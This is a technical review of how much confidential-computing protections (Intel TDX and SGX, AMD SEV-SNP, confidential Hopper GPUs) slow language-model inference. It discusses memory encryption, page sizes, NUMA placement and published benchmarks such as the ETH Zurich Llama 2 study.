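When a model runs entirely on a CPU, the protection applies to main memory rather than to a link to a GPU. In the most thorough test of how much this slows a language model, Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran Llama 2 on the same servers with and without protection. They presented the study at an IEEE symposium in October 2025. Intel provided the hardware and some other support.

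### The servers and the test runs

The group used two servers, each with two fifth-generation Xeons (Emerald Rapids) and 512 GiB of memory. The first had 32 cores per processor (Xeon Gold 6530) and the second had 60 (Xeon Platinum 8580). The group ran the basic comparison of bare metal, an ordinary VM, TDX and SGX on a single socket of the first server, meaning one processor and the memory attached to it. They ran the experiments on AMX, batch size and prompt length on the second server.

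Before testing any protection, Chrapek and colleagues timed several inference programs on bare metal. The fastest was PyTorch with Intel's extension, IPEX, which uses AMX. The serving program vLLM took about 50% longer, and Hugging Face's Transformers library about 100% longer. Both differences are far larger than any slowdown they later measured from SGX or TDX on one socket, so a poor choice of software can slow inference more than the protection does.

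In the basic comparison, each prompt had 1,024 tokens and each answer had 128. Throughput runs handled six requests at once and used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations of each answer. They kept four candidates per request, so each step processed 24 sequences. Latency runs handled one request with one candidate. Every experiment generated at least 1,000 tokens.

The group tested two number formats, bfloat16 and int8. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit floating-point format with the range of a 32-bit number but fewer digits. Int8 stores each weight as an 8-bit integer, which halves the data to read but requires quantizing the model (converting it to lower precision) first.

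The group excluded tokens from its latency plots as outliers if their times were more than three standard deviations from the mean. A 128-token answer would contain 0.8 such outliers on average.

### Virtualization and encryption on one socket

SGX adds about 5–6% overhead over bare metal, and TDX adds about 3–7% over an ordinary VM. The rest of the gap between TDX and bare metal comes from virtualization.

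Much of the virtualization overhead comes from address translation. In a VM, the processor translates each memory address twice, first from the program's address to the guest's and then from the guest's to the real location. SGX on bare metal needs only one translation. TDX also uses large memory pages less than an ordinary VM can, so some of its extra overhead comes from translation rather than encryption.

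*Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives a reason to attribute most of the remaining overhead to memory. It points out that the model does not use the disk or network while it generates text, which leaves protected memory accesses as the main source of overhead. Four of its six authors worked at Intel Labs.

Memory tests by another group support this. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) compared confidential and ordinary VMs at the Technical University of Munich, on a fifth-generation Xeon that Intel supplied. With TDX, a random read from memory took 16 nanoseconds longer, and peak bandwidth fell by 7.0–10.0%, depending on the mix of reads and writes. The largest drop was for reads alone, and decode mostly reads. A model limited only by memory bandwidth would therefore lose about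 10% of its throughput. Llama 2 lost somewhat less, as expected if it also spends time on arithmetic and on data already in the processor's caches.

In the 2024 version, Chrapek and colleagues measured overheads of 4.58–6.55% for SGX and 5.83–11.14% for TDX over bare metal, and 3.12–7.54% for TDX over an ordinary VM. They used the same model of server, and all of these figures are within about half a percentage point of the later ones. This agreement is evidence that measurement noise is low, but it is not an independent replication because the two versions share authors and a set-up.

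Int8 had a lower TDX overhead than bfloat16 in the throughput runs but a higher one in the latency runs. Chrapek and colleagues explain that int8 moves less data, which helps throughput. It also nearly halves the time per token, so a given delay on memory accesses is a larger share of each step. In every configuration, the time per token still stayed below 200 milliseconds, the group's figure for how long an average person takes to read a word.

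Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the group also tried Llama 3 8B, GPT-J 6B, Falcon 7B, Baichuan2 7B and Qwen 7B. Overheads ranged from 3.1% to 13.1%. The top of that range is a little above anything in the single-socket Llama 2 results, but it suggests that other dense models of this size behave similarly. (A dense model uses all of its weights for every token.)

### AMX and the relative overhead of TDX

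According to Intel, AMX consists of two-dimensional registers called tiles and a unit that multiplies them. A tile holds up to 16 rows of 64 bytes, enough for 16 × 32 numbers in bfloat16 or 16 × 64 in int8. One instruction multiplies two tiles and adds the product to a third, which holds 16 × 16 running totals. This involves 8,192 multiplications and as many additions in bfloat16, and twice as many of each in int8. The older AVX-512 instructions work on a single 64-byte row at a time.

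With bfloat16, AMX made Llama 2 7B only 1–4% faster at small batch sizes, because the processor mostly waits for weights to arrive from memory and faster arithmetic hardly helps. The gain grew to hundreds of percent at large batch sizes.

AMX might be expected to make the relative overhead of TDX worse. Suppose a step spends time a on arithmetic and time m on memory, one after the other, and TDX lengthens only the memory part, by a fraction e. The relative overhead is then

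e × m / (a + m)

If e is 10% and the two parts take equally long, the overhead is 5%. If AMX makes the arithmetic four times faster and changes nothing else, the overhead rises to 8%, even though the step takes less time.

Chrapek and colleagues instead found that AMX lowered the TDX overhead, by up to 30% for latency and up to 2% for throughput. The latency runs used both sockets, and the processors encrypt data that passes between them. Chrapek and colleagues believe that AMX reduces this traffic, which would explain the latency result. In the formula, AMX would then be reducing m as well as a. The throughput runs used one socket, so there was no such traffic to reduce.

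The 30% figure needs some caution because the group's chart shows overheads relative to an ordinary VM with AMX. The overhead shown for TDX without AMX therefore includes the slower arithmetic as well as the overhead of protection. Comparing TDX with an ordinary VM when both lack AMX would better isolate the overhead of protection.

Tests by a server manufacturer show no clear effect of AMX when the processor handles one request at a time. Dell Technologies' *Securing AI workloads on Dell PowerEdge with Intel Xeon processors* gives the latency of Llama 2 7B in a VM with and without TDX, on a fifth-generation Xeon. Dell Technologies averaged many runs of 100 requests each, using AVX-512 for 32-bit numbers and AMX for the two smaller formats:

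| Number format | Instructions | TDX overhead, 128-token prompt | TDX overhead, 2,048-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | AVX-512 | 2.12% | 2.81% |
| Bfloat16 | AMX | 2.66% | 2.91% |
| Int8 | AMX | 2.81% | 1.73% |

This test changes the number format along with the instructions, so it cannot isolate the effect of AMX, but a large benefit for TDX would probably have been visible. All six overheads are slightly below the ETH Zurich range for TDX over an ordinary VM. Dell Technologies also credits AMX with making the model 1.7 times faster in bfloat16 and 2.3 times faster in int8. Since AMX improved performance by only a few percent at small batches in the ETH Zurich tests, most of that speedup probably came from reading fewer bytes.

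### The 1,700% figure

With AMX disabled and the model in int8, Chrapek and colleagues measured overheads of up to 1,700% in latency and 96% in throughput. At those maximums, each token took 18 times as long, and throughput fell to one twenty-fifth of normal.

Both figures reflect missing software support in IPEX, not the overhead of TDX. IPEX had int8 routines for AMX but none for the older AVX instructions, and the group had quantized the model with AMX in mind, so without AMX the software fell back on a very slow alternative. The processor could have done better, since Intel's server chips have had AVX-512 instructions for int8 arithmetic since 2019. With bfloat16, for which IPEX does support the older instructions, the model slowed down much less at small batch sizes.

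The result still matters to anyone who rents a confidential VM, because an int8 model could run more than ten times slower if the provider's settings hide AMX from the guest. A customer could easily blame the encryption for the slowdown, but can check whether the VM exposes AMX with one command.

### Batch size and prompt length

Larger batches can reduce the overhead of TDX because the processor uses each weight it reads and decrypts for more sequences. Chrapek and colleagues compared TDX throughput with bare metal at different batch sizes, using one socket and prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. In int8, the overhead fell from 9–11% at small batches to 6% or less at a batch size of 64, where throughput stopped rising. In bfloat16, throughput levelled off at a batch size of around 512, and the overhead fell from 7–10% to 4–7%. The lowest bfloat16 overhead, about 2%, came at a batch size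 of 64, so larger batches did not always reduce it.

Latency showed no such clear trend. The group measured it on two sockets, where larger batches also send more data over the encrypted link between the processors.

The group then fixed the batch size at 64 and lengthened the prompts. The overhead fell until the prompts reached 2,048 tokens and rose after that. Longer prompts at first give the AMX units more work for each byte of weights. They also enlarge the KV cache, and Chrapek and colleagues suggest that beyond some length the processor fetches so much of it from main memory that memory becomes the bottleneck again. Part of the rise comes from virtualization, since the overhead of an ordinary VM rose too. The processor keeps only a limited number of recent address translations and has to look up more of them as the data grows.

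This explanation needs some refinement, because the full KV cache had outgrown the processor's own caches long before the overhead began to rise. The processor's caches hold a few hundred megabytes at most. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and 32 key-value heads of dimension 128, so each token takes up about 0.5 MB of KV cache at two bytes per number. With 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the KV cache takes up about 69 GB, roughly five times the size of the model's weights.

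The size of one head's keys and values for a single sequence may be what matters. They take up 1 MB at 2,048 tokens and 2 MB at 4,096, and each core of these processors has 2 MB of private cache. The model uses the same keys and values many times while it reads a prompt, so keeping them close to the core helps. The group did not measure cache misses by head, so this is a guess.

Newer models may reach the turning point later. Llama 3 8B has only 8 key-value heads per layer, so its KV cache is a quarter of the size for the same text.

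### Where the time goes inside the model

To find out which operations TDX slows down, Chrapek and colleagues timed each layer of Llama 2 7B with 128 input tokens, 128 output tokens and a batch size of 4. The model's 32 identical decoder blocks together took 99.9% of the time. In each block, self-attention combines information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. A normalization step rescales the input to each of these two parts.

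The normalization steps had the highest percentage overheads, but they accounted for only 3% of the block's time, and their measurements were noisy. The largest absolute increases in time came from self-attention and the feed-forward step that multiplies the data by large weight matrices and applies the SiLU function. Both operations move a lot of data, so the group concluded that memory encryption is a major contributor to the overhead.

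The trace is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it, because slower address translation would also affect the operations that move the most data. The trace does rule out a single operation as the cause. With larger batches and longer prompts, the same two operations still took the most time in the block, and self-attention's share grew.

### A retrieval pipeline inside TDX

Companies often combine a language model with a search over their own documents, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents may be more sensitive than the model, so the search needs protection as well. Chrapek and colleagues put the search software and its database, Elasticsearch, inside a TDX VM and tested three ways of finding documents:

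- BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by keywords.
- BM25 followed by a neural network that reorders the results.
- SBERT, a small language model that turns questions and documents into lists of numbers and compares them.

TDX slowed these searches by 6–7%, close to the overhead for text generation, even though keyword search is very different from multiplying matrices.

### Sapphire Rapids and AMD

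Google Cloud obtained similar results on the previous generation of Xeons, code-named Sapphire Rapids. *We tested Intel's AMX CPU accelerator for AI. Here's what we learned* (2024) compares three VMs: an older type without AMX, a newer type with AMX, and the newer type with both AMX and TDX. At a batch size of six, the newer VM without TDX ran Llama 2 7B 7.7 times as fast as the older VM, and with TDX it ran 7.3 times as fast. For the 13B model, the figures were 7.5 and 7.1. TDX therefore reduced throughput by about 5% for both models. It barely changed the time per token for a single request. Google Cloud, which sells these VMs, averaged its results over 50 runs.

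Google also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller language model, on the same machines. The speedup over the older VM was 4.54 times without TDX and 4.14 times with it, so TDX reduced the speed by about 9%.

Controlled evidence on AMD processors comes from older and smaller models. Misono and colleagues compared SEV-SNP on a fourth-generation AMD EPYC, and TDX on their Xeon, with ordinary VMs on the same machines. They ran AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and BERT-Large, a language model from 2018 that analyses text rather than generating it:

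| Test | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, added time | 4–5% | 3–4% |
| BERT-Large on 32 (AMD) or 28 (Intel) virtual cores, throughput loss | 5% | 9% |
| BERT-Large on 64 (AMD) or 56 (Intel) virtual cores, throughput loss | 16% | 18% |
| The same large VMs with idle polling, throughput loss | 2.3% | 4.3% |

Most of the loss in the third row came from threads going to sleep. BERT's threads repeatedly finish their share of a calculation and wait for the others. An idle virtual core halts and hands control to the hypervisor, and waking it requires further exchanges between the two. Calls that leave the VM took about 3.4 times as long as normal with SEV-SNP and 5.7 times as long with TDX. Misono and colleagues counted 99,450 such calls per second on the Intel machine while it ran BERT.

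Idle polling keeps a waiting core busy in a loop so that it never halts. This removed most of the loss, but it makes every virtual core appear fully occupied to the host, which leaves less capacity for other customers. Programs can also set their own threads to spin instead of sleeping. In a set of parallel scientific programs, that setting reduced the average slowdown from 73% to 5.9% on TDX and from 41% to 12.2% on SEV-SNP.

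Once Misono and colleagues dealt with the sleeping threads, the overheads of both technologies were in the same range as in the Llama 2 results. A CPU server that loses much more than 10% of its performance on one socket may therefore have a scheduling problem rather than slow encryption. Phoronix's *Evaluating The Performance Cost To AMD SEV-SNP On EPYC 9005 VMs* (2026) cites a typical overhead of 2–10% for general server work on AMD's newer EPYC 9005 processors.

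### When the protected machine looks faster

Some comparisons have found that models run faster with protection than without it. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2025) used the same type of processor as the basic ETH Zurich comparison. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced 25.67 tokens per second inside TDX, more than twice its speed outside. The advantage was smaller for larger models, and a 14-billion-parameter version was slower inside TDX.

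TDX adds work to memory accesses, and nothing in its design would double a model's speed, although Dong and colleagues suggest that it configures the processor's instructions more efficiently. Their unprotected run used a Docker container directly on the host, while the protected run used a VM with 62 cores. The two set-ups may have spread threads across cores and sockets differently, which can greatly affect a small model's speed. Running an ordinary VM with the same core assignments would have shown whether TDX caused any of the speedup.

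Rented machines add another source of error. In *A Reproducible Evaluation of Confidential Computing for AI Inference in Public Clouds*, Foschine, Takazono and colleagues used small Google Cloud VMs to run a model that converts documents into numerical form for searching. Throughput was 4.8–5.9% higher with TDX and 11.5–13.1% higher with SEV-SNP than without protection. The researchers point to differences in the physical hosts, storage and scheduling, which a cloud customer cannot control, rather than claiming that protection speeds up the model. They have no repeated measurements to show how much these differences vary. If such differences can produce an apparent gain of 13%, comparing a single pair of rented VMs cannot reliably measure an overhead of 5%.

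### Newer processors and mixture-of-experts models

The controlled tests of language models on CPUs cover Xeons only up to the fifth generation. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports tests with TDX on a newer Xeon host, but the model ran on an H200 GPU, so the results mainly reflect traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

No CPU test of a mixture-of-experts model appears to have been published either. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Chrapek and colleagues argue that these models rely on the same basic computations as Llama 2. However, the tokens in a batch are divided among the experts, so each expert's weights serve fewer tokens than the batch size suggests. TDX's overhead would therefore probably be closer to the 7–11% measured at small batches than to the 2% measured at a batch size of 64.

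## Memory experiments on CPUs: page size, sockets, enclave memory and mapped files

On one socket, Llama 2 ran about 3–7% slower under TDX than in an ordinary VM. The slowdown was much larger when the model ran across both sockets, and one processor setting raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%. Besides encryption, these differences depend on the size of the memory pages, which socket holds them, and whether they fit in the protected area.

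### What one memory access costs

Programs use virtual addresses, and the operating system maps these to physical memory in blocks called pages. When a core reads a weight, the processor goes through up to four steps:

1. The core looks for the page's address in its translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent translations.
2. If the translation is missing, the processor looks it up in page tables, which are themselves in memory. This is called a page walk.
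3. The core looks for the data in its caches, which hold it unencrypted. If the data is there, encryption adds nothing.
4. Otherwise the memory controller fetches a 64-byte line from main memory and decrypts it.

Decryption adds little to each access, since a random read took only 16 nanoseconds longer with TDX in Misono and colleagues' tests.

The second translation in a VM also lengthens the page walk, because the guest's page tables themselves hold guest addresses. If the guest's tables have g levels and the host's have h, one walk reads up to

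g × (h + 1) + h

table entries. With four levels each, that is 24 reads, against 4 without a VM. The processor caches many of these entries, so most walks need fewer reads from main memory. An SGX enclave on bare metal has the short walk, but the processor also checks that the page belongs to the enclave.

Other overhead occurs only once per page, when the host adds memory to the TEE and the guest accepts it. This lengthens start-up but doesn't slow later token generation, with two exceptions. The page size set at that point affects every later page walk, and if an enclave outgrows its protected memory, SGX has to move pages in and out repeatedly, which adds overhead each time.

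### Page size

Intel processors support pages of 4 KB, 2 MB and 1 GB. Larger pages need fewer translations and shorter walks. The table shows the difference for a 14 GB model, the size of Llama 2 7B at two bytes per weight, and a TLB with room for 2,048 translations:

| Page size | Pages in the model | Memory the TLB covers | Reads per walk, bare metal | Reads per walk, VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
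| 4 KB | 3,417,969 | 8 MB | 4 | 24 |
| 2 MB | 6,676 | 4 GB | 3 | 15 |
| 1 GB | 14 | The whole model | 2 | 8 |

The VM column assumes that guest and host use the same page size. If the sizes differ, a TLB entry covers only the smaller one.

Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX used 2 MB pages even when they had reserved 1 GB pages for it. To measure the effect of page size without TDX, they compared two ordinary VMs on both sockets of their smaller server, which has 32 cores per socket. One VM had 1 GB pages, and the other had "transparent" 2 MB pages, which Linux assembles automatically when it finds enough contiguous memory. The VM with 2 MB pages had 3.19–5.20% more overhead.

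That is more overhead than 2 MB pages should add if the model reads its weights from start to finish. Each of the server's 64 cores would need about 104 address translations per decode step. Even at a microsecond each, they would add only 0.1 milliseconds to a step that takes at least 23 milliseconds at the memory's peak speed, or less than half a percent. Either the cores looked up the same pages many times in a step, or Linux left part of the VM's memory in 4 KB pages. With 4 KB pages throughout, each core would need about 53,000 translations, and at 20 nanoseconds each, they would add about 5%. The study doesn't report the page or TLB-miss counts needed to tell which explanation is right.

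SGX manages its protected memory in 4 KB pages, so an enclave cannot use huge pages. SGX's overhead on one socket was only about 5–6%, which suggests that small pages are tolerable when the page walk is short.

TDX itself prevents the use of 1 GB pages. The TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs, adds memory to a running VM with a command that handles at most 2 MB at a time (Zhao, 2026, *Enhance tdh_mem_page_aug() to support huge pages*). Changing the host's settings therefore cannot recover the last few percent of performance.

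### Adding and accepting pages in TDX

A TDX guest starts with very little memory in place, typically about 4 MB, and gets the rest as it runs. Zhao (2026), in *TDX huge page support for private memory*, describes the process in a set of proposed changes to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. For a guest that accepts memory before using it, the steps are:

1. The guest issues an accept command for a page that the host has not yet supplied.
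2. The command fails, and control passes to KVM along with the page size that the guest requested.
3. KVM finds free memory and asks the TDX module to add it to the guest's protected page tables. It also flushes the processor's caches for each 4 KB of that memory.
4. The guest accepts the page and can use it from then on.

Acceptance prevents the host from quietly swapping a page for another one, since the guest cannot use a replacement that it has not accepted.

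The host and guest also have to agree on the page size. If the host has supplied 4 KB pages and the guest tries to accept a 2 MB page, the command returns an error and the guest should retry with 4 KB, according to a 2024 patch series posted by Yamahata. If the host has supplied a 2 MB page and the guest accepts 4 KB, KVM has to split the large page. Under Zhao's design, KVM never merges split pages, so a guest that accepts its memory in 4 KB pages will have more TLB misses for as long as it runs. In tests with a typical Linux guest, never merging pages barely reduced the number of large pages.

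Page size also affects start-up. A 14 GB model needs about 3.4 million page acceptances at 4 KB but fewer than 7,000 at 2 MB. If each acceptance took an assumed five microseconds, accepting the 4 KB pages would occupy one core for 17 seconds. Several cores can share the work, and the host can avoid most exits to KVM by supplying memory in advance. Zhao gives no timings, and Chrapek and colleagues timed text generation, so neither source reports the actual start-up delay for a large model.

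The TDX module also keeps a table of every page's state, which takes up roughly 0.4% of system memory, or about 2 GB on a 512 GB server (Edgecombe, 2026, *Dynamic PAMT*). A newer feature allocates most of this table only when a guest needs it and can shrink it by up to 100 times. The feature entered the main Linux kernel in October 2026 (Kernel Dispatch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Daily*). It frees memory but does not make a model run faster.

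### EPC paging and enclave exits

SGX can run an enclave larger than the enclave page cache (EPC), but only by paging. When the EPC is full, the host's SGX driver picks a page to remove and ensures that no core still has its address translation cached. The processor encrypts the page and writes it to ordinary memory, with a version number that prevents the host from returning an old copy. When the enclave next accesses that page, the driver loads it back, and the processor decrypts and checks it.

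Paging is slow for language models because every decode step reads all the weights of a dense model. If a 70-billion-parameter model with 140 GB of weights ran on a processor with a 64 GB EPC, the system would have to page at least half of the weights back in at every step. That is about 70 GB, or 17 million 4 KB pages. Assuming ten microseconds per page and work split evenly over 32 cores, paging alone would add more than five seconds per token.

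In practice it could be worse, because a system that always removes the least recently used page would remove each weight shortly before it was used again, so nearly all 140 GB could move at every step. Performance therefore drops sharply once a model outgrows the EPC. Chrapek and colleagues avoided this by configuring the largest EPC their servers allowed, so they measured SGX performance only for a model that fits.

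Enclave exits matter less while a model generates text, since it does not read files or use the network. The exits that remain most likely come from threads that run out of work. Such a thread may make a system call to sleep, which takes it out of the enclave. It also loses its cached translations for enclave memory, so more page walks follow when it returns. This resembles the sleeping-thread problem that Misono and colleagues found in confidential VMs, and keeping threads awake between short tasks should help here too.

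The study used a version of the OpenMP threading library suited to Intel processors and the TCMalloc memory allocator, which reduces paging. It lists enclave exits and EPC paging among the sources of SGX overhead but does not count or time either. When the whole model is in the EPC, the two together add at most the total overhead on one socket, which is 4.80–6.15%.

### Two sockets

In a server with two processor sockets, each socket has its own memory and reaches the other's through a link between them. This arrangement is called non-uniform memory access (NUMA). Software runs fastest when each thread reads mostly from its own socket's memory.

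When Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 across both sockets instead of one, the overhead of TDX rose from 5.51–10.68% to 12.11–23.81%. They attribute the increase to two causes. A dedicated unit encrypts data that crosses the link between the sockets and protects its integrity, which delays every remote read. KVM's TDX code also did not apply the bindings they had set in QEMU, the program that sets up the VM, to keep each part of the guest's memory on a particular socket.

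Their other two-socket comparisons suggest that much of the overhead has different causes:

| Comparison on two sockets | Overhead |
|---|---|
| TDX over bare metal | 12.11–23.81% |
| VM with 2 MB pages over VM with 1 GB pages | 3.19–5.20% |
| TDX over VM with 2 MB pages | 4–10% |

Dividing the first row by the other two gives an overhead of roughly 4–7% for ordinary virtualization with 1 GB pages, though the ends of the ranges may come from different runs. TDX's overhead relative to a VM with the same page size was 4–10% on two sockets, compared with about 3–7% relative to an ordinary VM on one. Encrypted links and poor placement can account for no more than that fairly small increase, unless the ordinary VM also had to use an encrypted link. Smaller pages and longer page walks, which slow any VM, account for at least as much of the total overhead.

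Memory placement mattered more for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. TDX was faster than an ordinary VM whose memory was not bound to the correct sockets, but considerably slower than one whose memory was, especially in latency. Both ordinary VMs used 2 MB pages.

None of the three met the group's target of 200 milliseconds per token, and memory bandwidth explains why, at least in bfloat16. The server's 16 memory modules can deliver at most about 614 GB per second, so reading 140 GB of weights takes at least about 228 milliseconds, before counting any time for protection or arithmetic.

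The group writes that it used two sockets because this model does not fit in one socket's memory. The model's bfloat16 weights should fit, since each socket has 256 GiB, but the software may have needed room for a second copy while it loaded and rearranged them. Even if the model had fit, a single socket would have taken at least twice as long per token.

SGX did far worse on two sockets, with overheads of up to 230%, or 3.3 times the normal time. The enclave sees all memory as a single NUMA node, so the system may put everything on one socket. If decode is limited by memory bandwidth and all the weights are on one socket, it can use only half of the server's memory channels. Each step would then take at least twice as long, a 100% overhead, even if the link between the sockets added no delay. Half of the threads would also have to read everything over that encrypted link, which could plausibly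 account for the rest of the overhead.

Chrapek and colleagues mention earlier work on placing enclave memory near the threads that use it, but they could not get satisfactory performance from SGX on more than one socket. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX after that generation of Xeons, so the problem may not matter on future processors.

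If a model fits on one socket, a server can run a separate copy on each, so neither has to use the link between sockets. Chrapek and colleagues give two-socket throughput as simply twice the single-socket figure. Running two copies does not shorten the wait for any one user, so it helps busy services more than those that need the lowest latency.

### Sub-NUMA clustering

Intel processors can also divide a socket into several NUMA domains, each with its own share of the cores and memory channels. This setting, called sub-NUMA clustering, is meant to speed up workloads such as machine learning by keeping data close to the cores that use it. In the ETH Zurich tests, it raised the TEE overhead from about 5% to 42%, and the group turned it off for all other experiments.

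This result is the clearest evidence that bad placement alone reduces performance, because domains on the same socket do not communicate over the encrypted link between sockets. Even a moderate imbalance can cause the loss. With two domains, an even split keeps all the memory channels equally busy. If two thirds of the reads go to one domain, that domain takes a third longer than it would with an even split, and the other cores wait for it. Together with the usual 5% overhead, this gives a total of 40%.

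A loss of this size on a single socket may come from the setting rather than from encryption, so the setting is worth checking first. A server's owner can change it in the firmware, but a cloud customer usually cannot.

### Placement and page size in newer kernels

Linux developers have since fixed the cause of the ignored bindings, at least on the host. KVM keeps a confidential VM's private memory in a special file called guest_memfd. Programs normally choose a NUMA node with the mbind system call, but mbind works on memory the program has mapped, and the host program could not map the guest's private pages. Garg (2025), in *Add NUMA mempolicy support for KVM guest-memfd*, explains that Linux therefore spread the guest's memory according to its default behaviour, whatever the VM software had requested. This matches what Chrapek and colleagues saw.

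Garg's patches make guest_memfd follow such requests. Christopherson (2025) submitted them in *KVM: guest_memfd: NUMA support and other changes for 6.19*, and Paolo Bonzini, who maintains KVM, accepted them for Linux 6.19 in November 2025. The developers' tests confirm that mbind accepts private memory, but not that the pages end up in the right place. Christopherson noted in an earlier message about the patches that the usual tool for checking placement needs ordinary page tables, which private memory lacks.

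The ETH Zurich measurements predate this change, so the two-socket figures for TDX may be too high for a newer host. VM software still has to request the placement, and the guest needs accurate information about which cores are near which memory. The patches do not affect SGX, which does not use guest_memfd.

Some TDX users may now get smaller pages than Chrapek and colleagues did. Their server used 2 MB pages, but it probably ran an early version of TDX support that had not yet been merged into Linux. Zhao's patch *KVM: TDX: Turn on PG_LEVEL_2M* (2026), which would enable 2 MB pages, suggests that the main version of KVM still mapped TDX memory in 4 KB pages in January 2026. A host running that version needs up to 512 times as many translations for the same memory as the ETH Zurich server did. Its TDX overhead could therefore be higher than the published figures, though the patches include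 no measurements with language models.

Support for 2 MB pages has progressed slowly. In May 2026, Christopherson applied only the first four of 45 patches in a series that included it (*TDX: Dynamic PAMT + S-EPT Hugepage*, 2026). The following month, *KVM: x86: MMU changes for 7.2* (2026) still described work on TDX's memory code as preparation for huge pages. Even with the patches, a host needs a recent TDX module, because older ones cannot guarantee that splitting a large page will finish if interrupts keep arriving.

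Cloud providers may be ahead of the public kernel. Christopherson, who works at Google, wrote that a version of the series based on a Google-internal kernel had been "moderately well tested". Two clouds with the same processor could therefore differ in TDX overhead because of page size alone. KVM has a counter that shows whether a host is using 2 MB mappings, but only the host's operator can read it.

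### Memory-mapped weight files

Many inference programs load weights by memory mapping. The program asks the operating system to make the file appear as a range of addresses, rather than copying it into memory. In an ordinary process this takes almost no time, because Linux doesn't read the file yet. When the program first touches a page, the processor raises a page fault. Linux then finds the data in its cache of recently used files or reads it from disk, and adds the page to the process's page tables. Several processes can share one cached copy, and a restarted program may find its weights already in memory.

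An enclave cannot safely use a file in this way, because the host can change the cached copy. Gramine must copy the data into enclave memory and check it, or decrypt it if the file is encrypted. Gramine does this when the program sets up the mapping, so the program waits for the whole range even if it needs only part of it. Each enclave also needs its own copy of the weights. Mapping therefore has little advantage over an ordinary read in SGX, and the enclave must be large enough for the entire file. Chrapek and colleagues set the enclave's size in advance, in the manifest file that Gramine reads at launch.

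In a TDX guest, mapping works as usual from the program's point of view, since the guest runs its own Linux and keeps its file cache in private memory. The first touch of a page can take much longer, however:

1. The program touches a weight, and the guest's Linux handles the page fault.
2. If the guest has no accepted memory free, it accepts a new page, which may require an exit to KVM.
3. The virtual disk delivers the data through shared memory, and the guest copies it into the private page.
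4. If the disk is encrypted, the guest decrypts the data in software. TDX does not protect stored files, so Chrapek and colleagues advise users to encrypt the disk themselves.

Later reads skip all four steps and have only the usual overheads of translation and memory encryption.

Reading the file into memory first moves this work to start-up, so the first user does not wait for it. It can also make later steps faster, because Linux usually maps files in 4 KB pages but can give ordinary program memory 2 MB pages, and because a program can place its own copy on the right socket more easily than it can place a shared file cache. However, the cache and the program may both hold the weights for a while, which takes up to 28 GB for a 14 GB model.

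Libraries that use AMX often rearrange weights into blocks that suit its tiles, which creates a new copy in ordinary memory even if the original file was mapped. Decode then reads only the copy, so mapping affects only load time. If a program instead reads weights directly from the mapped file, the first request after a restart triggers the page faults. Including that request in a benchmark adds the time for disk reads and page acceptance to the measured overhead of generating text.

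## Controlled comparisons of serving on one H100 or H200

Several groups have measured the throughput of whole serving systems, in which launches, copies and computation overlap, on one Hopper GPU (the generation of the H100 and H200) with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced throughput by between about zero and 41%.

### The source of "below 7%"

The most widely repeated figure for confidential GPUs, an overhead below 7%, comes from Zhu, Yin and Zhou (2024), in *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*. All three worked at Phala, the hosting company that later tested the B300. They used a 94 GB H100, an AMD host processor with SEV-SNP, and version 0.5.4 of vLLM. Their prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured speed with one request at a time, then the number of requests per second at full load:

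| Model | Off, one request | On, one request | Loss, one request | Loss, full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 132.4 tokens/s | 123.3 tokens/s | 6.85% | 3.22% |
| Phi-3 14B | 69.8 tokens/s | 66.6 tokens/s | 4.58% | 2.31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | 2.479 tokens/s | 2.482 tokens/s | −0.13% | −0.36% |

A later version of the paper adds an H200, on which Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.84% with one request at a time. The model's time to first token rose by about 19–21% on the two GPUs. On the H100, it rose from 24.2 to 28.8 milliseconds, a difference too small to notice in a chat.

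Zhu and colleagues conclude that the overhead shrinks toward zero as models grow. Between the two smaller models, the percentage falls because the added time grows far less than the total time per token. Confidential mode added 0.56 milliseconds to a per-token time of 7.56 milliseconds for the 8B model, and 0.69 milliseconds to 14.33 milliseconds for the 14B model. Text length made little difference. The 8B model lost 7.16% on conversations of up to 100 tokens and 6.65% on those of 501 to 1,500, with about 0.55 milliseconds added per token in both cases.

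The 70B result is much weaker evidence. At 2.5 tokens per second, each step took about 403 milliseconds, so an extra 0.7 milliseconds would have reduced throughput by less than 0.2%, and even an extra four milliseconds would have reduced it by only 1%. The unprotected baseline was also some 45 times slower than the memory limit, since this GPU can read the model's 35 GB or so of 4-bit weights in nine milliseconds. At half the speed that limit allows, the same 0.7 milliseconds would have reduced throughput by almost 4%.

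Verma and Drean report a similar pattern on a single H200, with an 8% throughput loss for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B. They don't give baseline speeds for either model, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from model size and how much from baseline speed.

Other details affect how far the Phala figures can be trusted. The paper doesn't give the number of runs. It describes switching the GPU's mode but not the VM's, so if SEV-SNP stayed on throughout, the figures exclude the processor's share of the overhead. It also lists an "inter token latency" of 1.55 seconds for the 8B model, which cannot be right if the model produces 132 tokens per second. At that rate, the model would produce about 200 tokens in 1.55 seconds, so the column probably shows the time for a whole answer.

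### Two rented machines in Azure

Chrapek and colleagues added an H100 test to their CPU study and found throughput losses between 4.4% and 7.5% for Llama 2 7B. The loss was smaller with larger batches and longer prompts. Results varied less from run to than in their CPU tests, which they expected because the GPU's memory is unencrypted. They used vLLM 0.8.5, which is newer than the version Phala used.

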